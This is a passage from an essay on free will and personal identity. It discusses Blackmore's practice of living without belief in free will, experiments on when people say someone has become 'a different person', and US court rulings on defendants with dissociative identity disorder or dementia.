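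John Searle argued that giving up the belief in free will is impossible. He said a determinist in a restaurant can't tell the waiter that she will wait and see what she orders, because saying this is itself a free act. Searle is right that she has to choose a dish, but she may not need any view about what made the choice in order to ask for spaghetti.

One cold evening Blackmore wondered whether to go out and see the village Christmas lights. She let the arguments come and go until she found herself reaching for her coat, and she didn't claim afterwards that an inner "I" had freely decided. When her students asked why anyone without free will would get up in the morning, she suggested they try it. They lay in bed until they were bored or wanted coffee or the toilet, and then, like Ruth, they got up.

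Blackmore denies that an inner self directs her body, but she accepts that persons, meaning whole human beings, make choices and can answer for them. She would keep prisons for their future benefits and give up only retribution. Her account describes only her own mind after decades of practice, and she admits that the feeling of free will sometimes comes back.

### "He's a different person now"

Most people never doubt that persons exist, but they often say that someone has become a different person. The philosopher Kevin Tobia studied when they say this, using the story of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848. In one version a kind man became cruel after the accident, and in the other a cruel man became kind. People were more inclined to say that he was no longer the same person when he had changed for the worse, although Tobia meant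 the two changes to be equally large.

In a Brains Blog symposium on this work, one commenter suggested that we expect people to improve, so a decline may seem like a bigger change than an improvement. Tobia had a similar suspicion. If a toddler who speaks in two-word sentences becomes an eloquent adult, we don't doubt that she is the same person, but we might if an eloquent adult gradually came to speak like a toddler. The commenter had run a small pilot study to test the idea, but it was inconclusive because people rated both the improvement and the decline as very large changes.

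Families seem to judge in a similar way. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported a survey of 248 relatives of patients with degenerative brain diseases. Changes in a patient's moral character contributed most to relatives' sense that the patient was no longer the same person, while memory loss had no measurable effect. This is surprising if memory links a person to their past, as many philosophers have thought. But the relatives may have been using "not the same person" in its everyday sense, since they knew whom they were visiting.

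Nichols and colleagues cite experiments by Hannah Tierney and others in which people's beliefs about how far a self persists affected their judgments about punishment. In five studies published in 2018, Christian Mott found that people think punishment becomes less appropriate as time passes, partly because they think the offender has changed. Many of Mott's participants would therefore probably agree with Parfit that Owen deserves less punishment at 64 than at 24.

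These results are hard to combine. Changes for the worse do most to make someone seem a different person, so if blame depended on seeming the same person, a robber who became crueller would be blamed less than one who reformed. As with Parfit's prizewinner, people probably respond to the reform itself.

Jennifer Rowe, another contributor to the symposium, treated identity and responsibility as separate questions in a real case. A man in his forties developed paedophilic urges that disappeared when surgeons removed a brain tumour and returned when the tumour grew back. He knew all along that acting on them was wrong. Rowe thought he remained the same man throughout, but that he should lose certain rights and responsibilities because he had lost control.

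The difference between good and bad changes could also mislead lawmakers. Katrina Sifferd, who organised the symposium, warned that we might too readily let the state alter offenders' minds, because a change for the better seems to leave the person intact. Changes for the worse raise a problem about advance directives, in which people state how doctors should treat them if they lose their faculties. Sarah Molouki pointed out that if a directive lapsed whenever the patient was no longer the same person, it would never apply, since it exists for that situation.

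### One defendant with several identities

Survey participants can rate from one to seven whether someone is the same person, but courts can't answer that way. In 1980 Ohio prosecutors charged a woman named Grimsley with drunk driving. Psychiatrists had diagnosed her with multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder, in which distinct identities take turns controlling someone's behaviour. She argued that discovering a lump in her breast had brought out "Jennifer", who had a drinking problem, and that "Robin", her usual identity, had not known about the drive and could not have stopped it.

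In *State v. Grimsley* (1982), the Ohio Court of Appeals rejected this defence: "There was only one person driving the car and only one person accused." The court held it was enough that the identity in control was conscious and acting voluntarily. It also rejected Robin's poor memory of the drive as an excuse, since the same excuse would cover every defendant with a blocked memory. Grimsley won a new trial, but only because the trial judge had wrongly refused her a jury.

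Locke had discussed a similar defendant, a man who remembers nothing of what he did when drunk. He thought human courts could justly punish the man, because they can prove what he did and he can't prove that he was unaware of it. On the day of judgment, though, nobody would have to answer for something they knew nothing of. The Ohio judges assumed for the sake of argument that Robin had been unaware, and still held her responsible. They treated the accused as the whole human being, with Robin and Jennifer as two of her states.

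Other judges have found it harder to decide which identity's mental state matters. Dea Wheaton took money from a saloon in Washington State while an identity called "Cassie" was in control. A psychiatrist told the court that there were two ways to assess her sanity. Under the "global" approach, which he preferred, a defendant is insane whenever the host, or main identity, was neither in control nor aware of what was happening. Under the "specific alter" approach, the court considers only the identity in control. The trial judge took the second approach and found her guilty. In *State v. Wheaton* (1993), the Washington Supreme Court let the verdict stand but refused to choose between the approaches because there was too little evidence.

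In an earlier case, a Georgia court declined to divide responsibility among "the various inhabitants of the mind". Of the earlier rulings reviewed, a 1984 decision by Hawaii's Supreme Court came closest to treating a defendant's identities as separate agents. It held that each personality may or may not be responsible for its acts and that the court must examine the sanity of each. It did not explain what should happen if one was found sane and another insane.

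According to the judges in *State v. Jones*, a federal appeals court relied on the global approach in *United States of America v. Bridget M. Denny-Shaffer* (1993). Denny-Shaffer, a nurse, took a newborn baby from a New Mexico hospital in 1991 and presented him as her own. Experts for both sides agreed that her host identity, "Gidget", had not consciously taken part in the abduction. The trial judge rejected her insanity defence because nobody had shown that the identity in control was insane. The appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, reversed her conviction and held that a jury should have been allowed to consider the defence.

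Neither approach treats the identities as separate persons. If Robin and Jennifer were two persons, jailing Jennifer for drunk driving would also jail an innocent woman, and acquitting both because Robin knew nothing would free a guilty one. Courts can accept these results only because they think one person is on trial. The global approach takes the divisions more seriously, but it still has to pick out a host. Denny-Shaffer's psychiatrist defined the host as the identity that society recognises as the person, so which identity counts as the host depends partly on which one other people know.

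Ohio has kept to its earlier view. Marlene Dumas, who had at least seven identities, drank brandy in her car and repeatedly rammed another car at a traffic light. The identity apparently in control during the attack, a "twin sister", told her, "I did it." The trial judge found that Dumas and all her identities knew that drinking and driving was dangerous. The Ohio Court of Appeals upheld her conviction in *State v. Dumas* (2012) and cited Grimsley's case, though it wrongly reported that Grimsley's conviction had also been upheld.

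Many experts doubt the diagnosis itself. William Greene, sentenced to life in prison for attacking his therapist, won a second trial so that he could present this defence. HeraldNet's *Multiple personality case goes to the jury* reports that the experts disagreed about whether he had the disorder, and that some doubted it exists. The jury convicted him again. HeraldNet's *Man's life sentence upheld* reports that when he appealed, the prosecutor described him as one man with conflicting impulses, whose impulse to commit the crime was stronger than his impulse not to.

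### Punishing a man who cannot remember

Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985, and a court sentenced him to death. Decades later, strokes left him with dementia and no memory of the killing. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that a state may execute a prisoner who has forgotten his crime, as long as he can rationally understand why the state wants to execute him. The Court also held that dementia, like delusions, can take away that understanding. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that people can understand the American Civil War even though nobody alive remembers it. The Court sent the case back to Alabama, and Madison died in prison in 2020.

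The ruling separates the questions of guilt and punishment, which Locke had joined. Madison was still the killer, whatever he had forgotten, because he was the same human being. Whether the state could execute him also depended on what he could now understand. This fits Shoemaker's suggestion that different practices may depend on different relations.

### What practice can tell us about persons

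As with TJ, a court can treat Grimsley as one defendant without discovering that she is one person. American law even lets people sue a ship. Judges need someone to fine or imprison, so they would have to settle on some unit even if eliminativists were right.

Common attitudes can still bear on the truth, because whether persons exist depends partly on what the word "person" requires. Stone thinks it requires a soul. The law requires much less, usually a living human being who was conscious and acted voluntarily, and many humans meet that standard. An eliminativist could reply that ordinary people require more, since both the Hindus and the Americans in the survey tended to agree that an essential core of the self never changes. But people can be wrong about something that exists, as biologists were about living things when they believed in a vital force.

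Practices such as monastic training and criminal trials are better evidence of how hard it would be to give up the concept of a person. Monastic training may change what people say about themselves much more than what they feel. A court that blamed identities instead of human beings in cases of dissociative identity disorder would need to know which identity was in control at each moment, and experts disagree about whether the disorder exists. People who want to abolish retribution can avoid these difficulties, because they don't have to deny that there are persons. A legislature could stop imposing long sentences that protect nobody without first deciding whether persons exist.
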